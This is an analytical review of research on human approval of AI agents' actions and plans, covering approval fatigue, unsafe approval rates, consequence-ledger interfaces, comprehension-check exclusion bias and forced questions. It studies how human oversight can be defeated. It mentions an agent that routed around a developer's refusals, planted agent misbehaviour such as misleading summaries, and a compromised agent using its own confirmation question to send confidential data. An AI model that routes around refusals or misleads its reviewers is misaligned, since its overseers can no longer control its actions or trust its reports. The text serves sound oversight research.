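In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and they may have been careless from the start.

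It is also unclear how fatigue affected the testers, if it was the cause. If they refused 3 per cent of ordinary prompts throughout, the rate among users, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they almost stopped noticing the difference between dangerous and ordinary commands. If their refusals of ordinary prompts also fell, they may have noticed as much as before but become more willing to approve. A warning that interrupts the routine might help with inattention, but people who see the danger and approve anyway need a reason to refuse.

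*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether people catch them. This measures the unsafe approval rate directly, whereas an ordinary log can be used to calculate it only if someone later finds out which proposals were harmful. The paper also suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the agent's operations become more complex. Review time is easy to record, but people also get faster with practice, so a shorter review is a weaker sign of inattention than a missed error.

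### Rejected plans

Anthropic takes the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single actions. That seems reasonable, because someone who has not read a plan is unlikely to object to it. But users may reject plans for reasons other than seeing a risk.

Developers often treat a plan as a draft. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers describe sending plans back because they want a different design. One tells the agent which of several approaches to take and asks it to follow the company's coding practices. Another asks it "why do you think we need two classes?" or questions how it has arranged the folders. A third keeps adding detail as long as each reply improves on the last. Developers can send a plan back for any of these reasons without thinking it would have done harm.

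The approval rate also depends on whether one counts plans or jobs. Suppose users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but eventually approve one for each of 100 jobs. They will have approved 100 plans and rejected about 64, so the approval rate is 61 per cent by plan and 100 per cent by job. Even if 5 per cent of all plans were harmful and users caught every one, 34 of every 39 rejections would be for other reasons.

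Refusing a single action is ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues point out that a person may object to one step or to the whole approach, and that a "deny" button does not distinguish between them. One developer they interviewed refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The developer could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits those refusals were meant to set. People also refuse because they would rather do a risky job themselves, as this developer prefers to do with deletions. Such a refusal does show some awareness of risk, even if the proposal was harmless.

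A company could learn more by asking users to choose a reason when they reject a plan. "This would delete something I need" and "I prefer another design" look identical in an approval rate, but only the first suggests that the reviewer foresaw a loss.

### Four ways of asking for approval

Hossain and colleagues measured approvals of both harmful and harmless proposals, so their results can separate sensitivity from bias. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

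The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done. The last interface, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones in a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would transfer it to the auditor, and then had to judge whether that broke the user's rule.

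| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the two, so 0 is perfect, and someone who always claims to be 50 per cent sure scores 0.25. People who saw more information were more accurate and better at judging when they were right.

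The table gives a sensitivity of about 1.26 for the conventional prompt (1.38 − 0.13, calculated before rounding), about 1.45 and 1.60 for the two intermediate interfaces, and about 1.77 for the ledger (1.07 + 0.70). Reviewers' bias towards approval fell at each step, from 0.75 with the conventional prompt to 0.19 with the ledger.

Both changes reduced unsafe approvals, and the change in bias probably reduced them more. If reviewers had only become less ready to approve, the formulas predict that the unsafe approval rate would have dropped from 55 to 33 per cent and the legitimate approval rate from 92 to 79 per cent. If only their sensitivity had improved, the unsafe approval rate would have dropped to 45 per cent and the legitimate approval rate would have risen to 95 per cent. The ledger therefore outperformed the conventional prompt partly because people rejected more proposals, while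 their better judgement limited how many harmless ones they refused. These estimates are rough because they pool 20 people per interface, who may have differed in how readily they approved proposals.

The evidence that the ledger improves on the log is much weaker. After adjusting for differences such as task and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes zero. The intervals for comprehension and legitimate approvals also include zero. Only the interval for time saved, about five seconds per decision, narrowly excluded zero. The study was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to a particular analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

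There is stronger evidence that giving people more facts reduces unsafe approvals than that arranging the facts around consequences does. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, which shows less information. The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on links across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

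Comprehension rose and unsafe approvals fell from each interface to the next, as one would expect if understanding a proposal helps people refuse harmful ones. But Hossain and colleagues report the two separately, as group averages, so it is not clear whether the people who approved harmful proposals were the ones who had misunderstood them. People using the ledger answered 81.7 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly and still approved almost a quarter of the harmful proposals. Some may have understood a proposal's consequence without connecting it to the user's rule.

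The even split between harmful and harmless proposals also makes it hard to apply these rates to ordinary work. In the experiment, people with the ledger approved 55 per cent of all proposals. If they kept the same habits where only 1 per cent were harmful, they would approve 85 per cent, and only one refusal in 20 would stop any harm. Few people would tolerate so many needless interruptions for long, so they would probably start approving more readily. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they call for studies that vary how often violations occur. Anthropic's testers, who met a single planted command, approved it 86 per cent of the time. The difference between the two studies' results is consistent with habituation, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute it to rarity alone.

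### What developers say their approvals rest on

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are. Even so, people who read every request carefully could still approve 97 per cent of them if nearly all were harmless.

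Most reviewers rely on signs of risk rather than working out everything an action would do. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81 per cent were more willing when the agent's access had clear limits. Two-thirds were less willing when a request did not fit the task, and 77 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Eighty-two per cent were more likely to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment, which supports the suspicion that some of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command because they were in a test.

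These signs are sensible and probably help people approve harmless actions quickly. But they would not have helped much in the invoice case, because nothing in the request itself looked risky. Even a careful developer would approve that request if she checked only for these signs.

Familiarity and time pressure also affect approvals, though neither has much to do with how risky a particular action is. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver something and said they read none of the agent's output, only testing it afterwards. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. A system that learned from those approvals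 would approve more actions on behalf of users who had stopped checking them.

The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Many assumed the agent had done what its plan described, so they checked the plan instead of the work. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the changes. For these developers, approving a plan can also settle much of the later review, so a risk they miss in the plan may not be examined again.

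Some developers trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One said he usually has to trust the model on the technical details of a library he has never used. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but he admitted that he was not a good judge of Go code.

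## Comprehension checks and exclusion rules

Researchers use the word "check" both for questions that test whether participants were paying attention and for questions that test whether they understood what they were approving. They often exclude the data of people who fail, so the approval rate they report can depend heavily on which check they used. The developer who released the Go feature had read every line, so he would have passed any attention check, but he might have failed a question about what the code does when two customers use it at once.

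### What each check tests

The shared drive in the earlier example has 200 gigabytes free and gains 10 gigabytes of new files a week. An agent proposes to move 6 gigabytes of old files elsewhere every week. Before counting an approval of this plan, a researcher could check the approver's attention, grasp of the instructions, knowledge of the plan's content, or understanding of how the drive will behave.

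Attention checks usually have nothing to do with the plan. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, describe one that asks for participants' favourite colour after a paragraph telling them to select both red and green regardless. Someone who selects both has read that paragraph but may still skim the plan, and someone who skipped the paragraph may study a plan that interests him. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, advise making the check resemble the study's other questions, because the more it differs from them, the less it shows about how people read them.

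A single attention check is also a rough measure. Between 60 and 70 per cent of people passed the checks Berinsky and colleagues used, depending on the question. A follow-up, *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (2019), reports that two grid questions and two multiple-choice questions work well.

A check on the instructions might ask a participant what will happen when she presses "approve". If she thinks she is grading the plan's writing, she may approve a dangerous plan because it is clearly written. Passing the check shows that she and the researcher agree on what approval means, but not that she understands the plan.

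A researcher could check whether the approver knows what the plan says by asking how much the agent will move each week. The approver can pass by finding the number 6 in the text, so the question tests little more than whether she can restate the plan.

The check on the drive's behaviour might ask whether the drive will have more free space in ten weeks than it has now. It will have less, about 160 gigabytes, and to work that out the approver has to compare what the agent removes with what the staff add. This question comes closest to testing whether she understands the risk, but it covers only one. She could answer correctly without knowing that current spreadsheets depend on the old files. The question also draws her attention to free space, so she may answer correctly without having thought of the problem when she approved the plan.

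People can also pass by guessing. If 40 of 100 participants know the answer to a question with four options and the other 60 guess, about 15 of the guessers will pass, so more than a quarter of those who pass will not have known the answer. Some attention checks also test judgement. Planorama's attention checks, which seven users failed, included some with a clearly incorrect plan.

### How exclusion changes the question

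Suppose 200 people judge a risky plan and then answer a question about how the system will behave:

| Check on the system's behaviour | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Passed | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Everyone | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The approval rate is 60 per cent for everyone and 30 per cent if the researcher excludes those who failed.

A company that wants to know how often reviewers like these would approve the plan needs the 60 per cent figure, because it does not know which reviewers misunderstand and so cannot remove them. The 30 per cent figure is useful to a company that would let people review such plans only after passing this check. It also helps to show whether people who can work out the danger will accept it.

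Neither figure predicts what the 120 would do if someone taught them how the system behaves. Those who passed may also be more experienced or more cautious, so they might have refused more often anyway. Estimating the effect of teaching requires an experiment in which the researcher teaches a random half of the participants.

The table gives a more direct answer about what an approval shows. Of the 120 people who approved the risky plan, only 24 (20 per cent) passed the check. Excluding everyone who failed automatically raises this figure to 100 per cent, but it also discards 96 of the 120 approvals. Similarly, if Cronin and colleagues had dropped every student who could not say when the store was fullest, they would have had no errors on that question to report.

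A researcher might plan to exclude participants who failed a comprehension check only if excluding them changes the result. That is reasonable when the check covers the study's instructions, because a large change suggests that confused participants distorted the data. When the check covers the system's behaviour, the same rule would remove participants who misunderstood the system only in the studies where their misunderstanding affected their decisions.

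### The case for exclusion

Oppenheimer and colleagues give good reasons to exclude participants who do not read the study materials. They asked 213 people at New York University how much they would pay for a can of soda that a friend would fetch from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. In earlier research, people offered more when the drink came from a resort. The two versions of the question differed by only a few words, and 46 per cent of participants failed an attention check that followed.

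Across all participants, the source of the soda made no significant difference to the price they offered, so a study that kept everyone would have missed a well-known effect. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for soda from the resort and $2.05 for soda from the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, but their answers varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

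A little arithmetic shows how costly inattention can be. Suppose a treatment affects only the people who read it, and 54 per cent do. The average effect is then 54 per cent of its size among readers. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a study that keeps everyone needs

1 / 0.54² ≈ 3.4

times as many people as a study made up only of readers. A study that recruits the same mixture and drops the non-readers needs 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9 times as many. Exclusion therefore cuts the number to recruit by nearly half. It would save even more if the non-readers' answers were more scattered, as they were for the soda.

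The soda experiment is less conclusive than the contrast between the two groups suggests, because a direct test found no significant difference in how they responded. In a more persuasive second experiment, another 144 people took the attention check first, and the 50 who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Those 50 then offered $3.23 for soda from the resort and $2.13 for soda from the store, much like those who had passed the first time. Apparently they had missed the few words that mattered, and responded normally once they read them. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommend making people repeat an early check, where possible, rather than excluding them.

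Repeating a comprehension check works less well when people have misunderstood the material. Some of the students who had to keep trying the department-store problem never identified the minute when the most people were in the store.

Requiring attention may also make participants more careful than reviewers usually are. Many of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues skim permission requests or approve by default, and a study that drops everyone who skims cannot show how skimmers' approvals turn out. But a careless participant does not always represent a careless reviewer, because someone filling in a survey for a few dollars has less reason to read than someone whose own files are at risk.

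Berinsky and colleagues recommend reporting results for both attentive and inattentive people. Inattention damaged their data, since people who failed an attention check were less likely to notice when a scale of political opinions changed direction. But women and older people passed more often, and black respondents less often, so dropping those who failed would have changed whom the sample represented.

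### Checks placed after the treatment

Excluding participants can do more harm in an experiment that compares groups. The treatment is whatever the researcher varies between the groups, such as an explanation attached to the plan. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in approval too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. But if the treatment affects who passes a later comprehension check, dropping those who fail leaves groups that are no longer similar.

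Suppose two groups each contain 40 careful people, 25 per cent of whom approve a harmful plan, and 60 careless people, 80 per cent of whom approve it. One group receives an explanation, which changes nobody's decision but lets 30 of the careless people pass a comprehension check.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people, who all pass | 10 of 40 approve | 10 of 40 approve |
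| Careless people who pass | none | 24 of 30 approve |
| Careless people who fail | 48 of 60 approve | 24 of 30 approve |
| Approval, everyone | 58% | 58% |
| Approval after exclusion | 25% | 49% |

After exclusion, the explanation seems to have nearly doubled approval of a harmful plan. The whole difference comes from the careless people who now pass. They make up 30 of the remaining 70 and approve 55 percentage points more often than careful people, which adds

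30/70 × (80 − 25) ≈ 24 points.

The researcher could not correct for this without knowing who was careless, and a real study rarely measures that well.

The bias can also hide a benefit. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) imagine a civics class that makes some pupils more interested in politics and more likely to vote. Suppose a researcher compares only the pupils whose interest is low afterwards. Those who took the class are the ones it failed to interest, while those who did not take it still include many whom it would have interested. The class may therefore seem to have reduced voting. Adjusting for interest in a statistical model causes the same problem as dropping people, and so would adjusting for reviewers' scores on a comprehension check taken after an explanation.

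Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. They found 35 in which researchers excluded participants or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have affected, including 19 in which they excluded participants. In nine articles, researchers used a variable that their own analyses had shown the treatment affected.

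Excluding people who fail a comprehension check can bias a comparison between groups even if equal numbers fail in each group. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove this in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, with an example that can be restated in terms of plans. A third of people approve the plan whichever format they see, but pass the check only if they see a diagram. Another third refuse it whichever format they see, and pass only if they see text. The rest refuse it and pass with either format. Two-thirds then pass in each group, but the approval rate among those who pass is 50 per cent with the diagram and zero with the text, even though the format changed nobody's decision.

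Aronow and colleagues also found such a difference in practice when they repeated a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on attitudes to nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90 per cent chance of success, and that a conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance. They were then asked whether the nuclear option was equally, moderately or much more effective. The original study dropped participants who answered wrongly, but Aronow and colleagues kept data from all but three of their 2,733 participants.

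About the same share of people failed the comprehension check when the conventional strike had a 90 per cent chance of success (6.4 per cent) as when it had a 45 per cent chance (7.5 per cent). But after weighting to match the original sample, women made up 25 per cent of those who failed in the first group and 64 per cent in the second, so the exclusion rule would have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

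Exclusion also affected the main result. When no participants were excluded, support for a nuclear strike was practically the same whether the conventional strike had a 70 or a 45 per cent chance of success. Some participants had failed the check because they considered the drop from 90 to 70 per cent large, when the expected answer was "moderate". They had presumably read the numbers correctly and disagreed about what to call the difference. Someone who calls a plan's risk "serious" when the researcher's answer is "moderate" could fail a comprehension check in the same way.

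Researchers could instead try to estimate the treatment's effect on people who would pass whichever version they saw. Aronow and colleagues derive the highest and lowest approval rates this group could have, given the data. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 people pass without the explanation and 70 of 100 pass with it, so at least 10 in 100 would pass either way. As far as the researcher can tell, all ten might approve or all might refuse, so their approval rate could be anything from zero to 100 per cent in either group.

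Assuming that the explanation never causes anyone to fail helps somewhat. The 40 people in each group who would pass without it would also pass with it. Their approval rate is 25 per cent without the explanation and somewhere between 10 and 85 per cent with it. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 60, although the true effect in the example is zero.

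### Asking before or after the decision

Aronow and colleagues do not object to excluding people who fail a check given *before* the treatment, because the treatment cannot have affected who passed. The result applies only to the kind of people who pass, but the comparison between the groups is fair. Checks on attention and instructions can usually come before the treatment.

It is harder to decide when to ask a question about the plan. Asking what will happen to the free space before participants make their decision may alert them to the risk the researcher wants to see if they notice on their own. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off for experiments in general in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Asking first can change how people respond to the treatment, while asking afterwards can bias any analysis that divides people by their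 answers. They also cite evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks, so a short break may not solve the problem.

Even an ordinary attention check may change how participants approach later tasks. *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation checks does not attenuate survey context effects* (2016) notes such changes, although, according to its title, the checks did not weaken the context effects under study.

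In studies of plan approval, it seems best to check attention and understanding of the instructions first, then ask for the decision, and then ask about the plan. Researchers would report answers about the plan as a result, not use them to exclude participants. However, people who have just approved a plan may answer in ways that justify the approval. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a random half of participants about the plan before the decision and the rest after it.

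### Answers written by AI

Participants in online studies can paste the questions into a chatbot or have an agent fill in the whole survey. Attention checks are a poor defence against this because they catch people who don't read the questions. A language model processes the entire question and can easily follow an instruction such as "select red and green".

Exclusion could even make the problem worse. If AI passes the checks, its share of the remaining responses grows as more people fail. Suppose AI wrote 10 of every 100 responses and all ten pass. If 65 per cent of the people pass an attention check, the AI share rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. If the researcher uses a comprehension check about the system's behaviour that only 40 per cent of people pass, the AI share rises to about 22 per cent.

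The effect on the approval rate depends on how the AI judges plans. If it rejects the dangerous ones, people will seem better at spotting danger than they are. Written explanations may not expose these responses, because a language model can convincingly explain why it rejected a plan.

Researchers can use the survey company's indicators of automated answering and add questions designed to detect AI. Both methods will miss some AI responses and may flag some careful human ones. Excluding flagged responses can also bias a comparison if one version of the plan is harder to read and leads more people to ask a chatbot for help. Supervised sessions make it harder to use a chatbot. Among students with little motivation, supervision also reduced the failure rate on Oppenheimer and colleagues' attention check from 28.7 to 14.0 per cent.

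Reviewers at work may ask a second AI system about a plan. A study of that practice should allow it and record when people do it. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell whether a correct answer on a comprehension check reflects the reviewer's understanding or the second system's output.

### Exclusions in the permission-rules experiment

Yan ran the permission-rules experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid each participant $10 for about 11 minutes. Before collecting the data for her main tests, she registered rules for excluding people based on how long they took and how they answered the survey. These rules reduced 121 complete submissions to 113. The paper does not state the cut-offs, and neither rule tested whether participants understood the agent's actions.

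Registering an exclusion rule in advance stops researchers from choosing the exclusions that give the most attractive result. It does not prevent bias if the treatment affects who is excluded, which could happen here with a minimum time limit. People who judged every action spent an average of 142 seconds on their decisions. Those who wrote rules for the actions spent 129 seconds, including the time to write them, and those in a third group, in which a model allowed some actions without their approval, spent 120. A limit meant to catch people who rushed could therefore exclude more participants from the faster groups.

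The eight exclusions cannot explain why the rule-writers blocked fewer of the actions outside the task (about 40 per cent) than the people who judged every action (about 60 per cent). In the worst case, four of the excluded people were rule-writers who had blocked all seven of these actions, and the other four had judged every action and blocked none of the seven. Including them would reduce the gap from 20 percentage points to about 8.

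After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 points (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writers also blocked 14.5 points less than the third group, but that difference was no longer reliable after she corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves allowed few actions outside the task. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 actions outside the task that went ahead, they had approved 133 individually when the agent asked.

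Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the first 100 submissions, so assignment was not fully random. The gap was 25.0 points among the 94 people who remained from those first 100, so the later recruits did not create it.

The experiment shows much more about what people approved than about what they understood. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied. These ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, although the share of actions blocked did. The experiment included no questions with right answers, so its results cannot show whether people who let the agent read their private messages misunderstood the request or did not mind.

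The answers participants gave before the simulated day help a little. They said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. Rule-writers later received 56 requests for actions outside the task that they themselves had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. Yan notes that they may have reconsidered in the particular case. Asking these questions beforehand kept the treatment from biasing the answers, but some of the questions described the same kinds of overreach that participants would soon have to judge. This may have made them more alert than ordinary users, in which case the study understates how often people approve such actions.

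At the end, participants saw a list of the actions the agent had carried out and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The paper does not report their answers. They would be especially useful for the call to the airport, which almost everyone approved. If most people were fine with the call, it would be misleading to count their approvals as failures of oversight. If many said they had not wanted it, they had probably approved carelessly or misread the request.

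Contentment with the approved actions would still be weak evidence that people understood the risks. The agent read no real messages and spent no real money, so nothing happened in the simulation that could change anyone's mind. Someone who did not see why a public post about her travels was risky would presumably still be fine with it five minutes later. The list also left out blocked actions, so it could not show whether people regretted any refusals.

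Comparing these answers between groups would also repeat the problem of exclusion after treatment. Each person rated only the actions that had gone ahead, and the permission system affected which ones did. A group that blocked everything it disliked would report high satisfaction with the rest. It would be fairer to compare the number of unwanted actions per participant, including participants who had none.

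### What a study should report

Researchers studying plan approval should report how many people in each group started, finished, failed each check and were excluded under each rule. The number who quit partway matters because a tedious interface may drive away impatient participants and leave a more careful group. Researchers should also report the wording of each check, its pass mark, when participants saw it, and whether the exclusion rule was chosen before the results were known.

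The main comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they passed a later check. It should give separate approval rates for harmful and harmless plans. If the researcher also reports results for people who passed a check after the treatment, she should include the range of effects that the data allow. She should report the number of suspected AI responses and give results with and without them.

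Studies should also report approval and comprehension check results together for the same people, which Hossain and colleagues did not do. For the 200 people in the first example, four counts would be enough: 24 passed and approved, 56 passed and refused, 96 failed and approved, and 24 failed and refused. Readers could then calculate the approval rate with or without exclusion, and see that four out of five approvals came from people who failed the check.

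## Whether explanations and forced questions help reviewers

If most people who approve a risky plan have misunderstood it, designers could try to help reviewers understand the plan before they approve it. They could attach an explanation, make reviewers answer a question, let them rewrite the plan, or give them a clearer record of the agent's work.

An explanation or a forced question might change a reviewer's accuracy, which is how often she accepts sound plans and refuses flawed ones. It might instead change her confidence in her own judgement, or her trust in the agent. An aid that raises confidence or trust without raising accuracy may do harm, because she will make the same mistakes and be less inclined to recheck the plan.

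### An explanation that gives the answer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants saw each ball's starting point and destination, along with a numbered list of moves. Nothing about the rooms was hidden, so a patient reader could follow the moves and check whether each ball reached the right place.

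Each person judged two of GPT-4o's plans without help and two with an explanation. One plan in each pair was wrong, so someone who accepted every plan would get one of each pair right. On average, people got 1.52 out of 2 right without help and 1.76 with an explanation, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02).

But the explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and participants read it before they accepted or refused the plan. For a wrong plan, it also named the fault, such as a ball that the robot had failed to move. Without the explanation, participants learned whether the plan was correct only after deciding. Anyone who believed the explanation could therefore score two out of two without reading the plan, so the gain does not show better understanding. Oddly, the average was only 1.76, which means that about one judgement in eight went against the explanation.

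The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, knowing which plans worked. An agent that detected an error in its plan would presumably correct it, and one that missed the error would explain why the plan was right. Such an explanation persuaded Grigorev. A better test would show readers where each ball ends up and let them compare that with the goal, much as Hossain and colleagues' ledger showed an action's consequence and let the reviewer judge it.

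The explanation had no significant effect on trust. Before learning whether the plans worked, people rated their trust in a conventional search program, whose plans were always correct, at 5.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97 for GPT-4o. Some of them could apparently tell good plans from bad ones unaided, although they had already seen how the first plan turned out when they judged the second.

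### Questions about assumptions and changes

A forced question is one the reviewer must answer before continuing. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two forced questions with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that followed it, both produced in advance with GPT-4o. Three of the five plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the forced question, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Participants were counted as overrelying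 on the AI when they wrote feedback that accepted work containing an error.

One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in it, by choosing from a list or writing an answer. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

For the plan to archive an office's old files, the assumptions question could lead the manager to ask how the computer knows when somebody last opened a file. The what-if question would probably lead her to the deletion step, because it looks the most dangerous. She might then think carefully about a failed deletion and never consider the file dates.

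Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the what-if group. The difference between these two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), and its reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question. The assumptions question may have helped, or the what-if question may have distracted people from the errors.

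The assumptions group wrongly rejected error-free work no more often than other participants did, although only two tasks tested this, and one was a very short warm-up.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). People who answered only the assumptions question reported less mental demand than people who answered both questions (p = 0.01), but not significantly less than people who answered only the what-if question.

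A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, seems to contradict the main result. It estimates accuracy at 33 per cent for the assumptions question, 42 per cent for both questions, 52 per cent for no question and 58 per cent for the what-if question, the reverse of the order in the unadjusted data. The effect of planted errors is also reversed, with people estimated to do better on the tasks that contain them.

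The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted right answers as wrong. These percentages would then be error rates, and the assumptions group would be the most accurate. It is still unclear whether that group was more accurate than the group with no question, because the appendix gives two tests of that comparison with conflicting results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

The two questions also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o had written a list of possible assumptions for each step, along with one false option, whereas the what-if question used a fixed template. People who looked for assumptions therefore received new information about the plan, some of which may have pointed to the error. A fairer comparison would give a list of suggestions to both groups or to neither. Both questions also work less well when the error is a missing step, because reviewers can choose only among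 the steps listed.

Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished the study in the group with no question and only 45 in the group with the assumptions question. If the groups started out equal in size, at least a quarter of the assumptions group left early. If the less careful people left, those who remained would have caught more errors even if the question didn't help them. However, 59 people finished in the group that answered both questions, so the assumptions question itself probably did not drive people away.

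According to the abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful, even though it was less effective. The ratings support this only weakly, because the difference between the two questions was not significant. People rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried both questions, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

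These interviews suggest that the questions work by making people look at steps they had skipped. Five of the 12 people had gone to the draft first and largely ignored the plan. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked to name an assumption, they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source material.

All the participants could read the finished draft as well as the plan. Someone who approves an agent's plan before execution has only the plan. The assumptions question might be more useful to that person for this reason, or it might be much less useful if participants were finding the errors in the draft.

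### Predicting what the agent will do

A reviewer could also predict an action's effects before approving it. This resembles the exercise in which people tried to explain how a zipper works and found they could not, except that the reviewer can check the prediction against what the agent later does.

In *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri describes a pilot study of this idea with high school computer science students, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026. The study compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with one that first requires an independent prediction and one that asks a checking question written by the agent. The agent's planted misbehaviour includes changing a hidden setting, failing to mention a side effect and giving a misleading summary. To distinguish better judgement from general suspicion, Sabri records how often students catch these problems and how often they flag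 harmless requests.

The abstract gives neither results nor the number of students, so the pilot offers a method but no evidence yet that prediction helps. Students in a classroom may also put more effort into a question than a programmer who has already seen it many times, although the pilot does use repeated approvals to study habit.

The condition in which the agent writes the question tests whether a compromised agent could exploit the question. In the earlier invoice case, the agent could have asked the user to confirm the auditor's address. The user would have checked the address, found it correct, and sent the confidential rows with more confidence. Having someone else write the question would avoid this problem, but that person would need to know which facts matter.

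### Rewriting a plan

Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit from letting participants make a limited revision to the robot's plan, even though people who can change a plan have a reason to study it. Participants chose one of two lines in the plan, GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onward, and participants then judged the new plan. They averaged 1.38 correct judgements out of two, compared with 1.52 without revision. The difference is about four judgements across the whole group and could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

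Average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 after the revision and fell from 3.97 to 3.85 when people could not revise, but this difference was not significant either. Chen and colleagues suggest that people expected the planner to correct itself on a second attempt, though they had little reason to, since the same model wrote both versions.

*Plan-Then-Execute* gave people much more control. Its 248 participants used a simulated daily assistant, built on GPT-3.5, for six tasks. Some could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Some could join the execution by approving or changing each instruction that the assistant produced from the plan. Others could do both or neither. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final results were correct:

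| Task | Plan score as written | Plan score after editing | Correct, no involvement | Correct, edited plan | Correct, joined execution | Correct, did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
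| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

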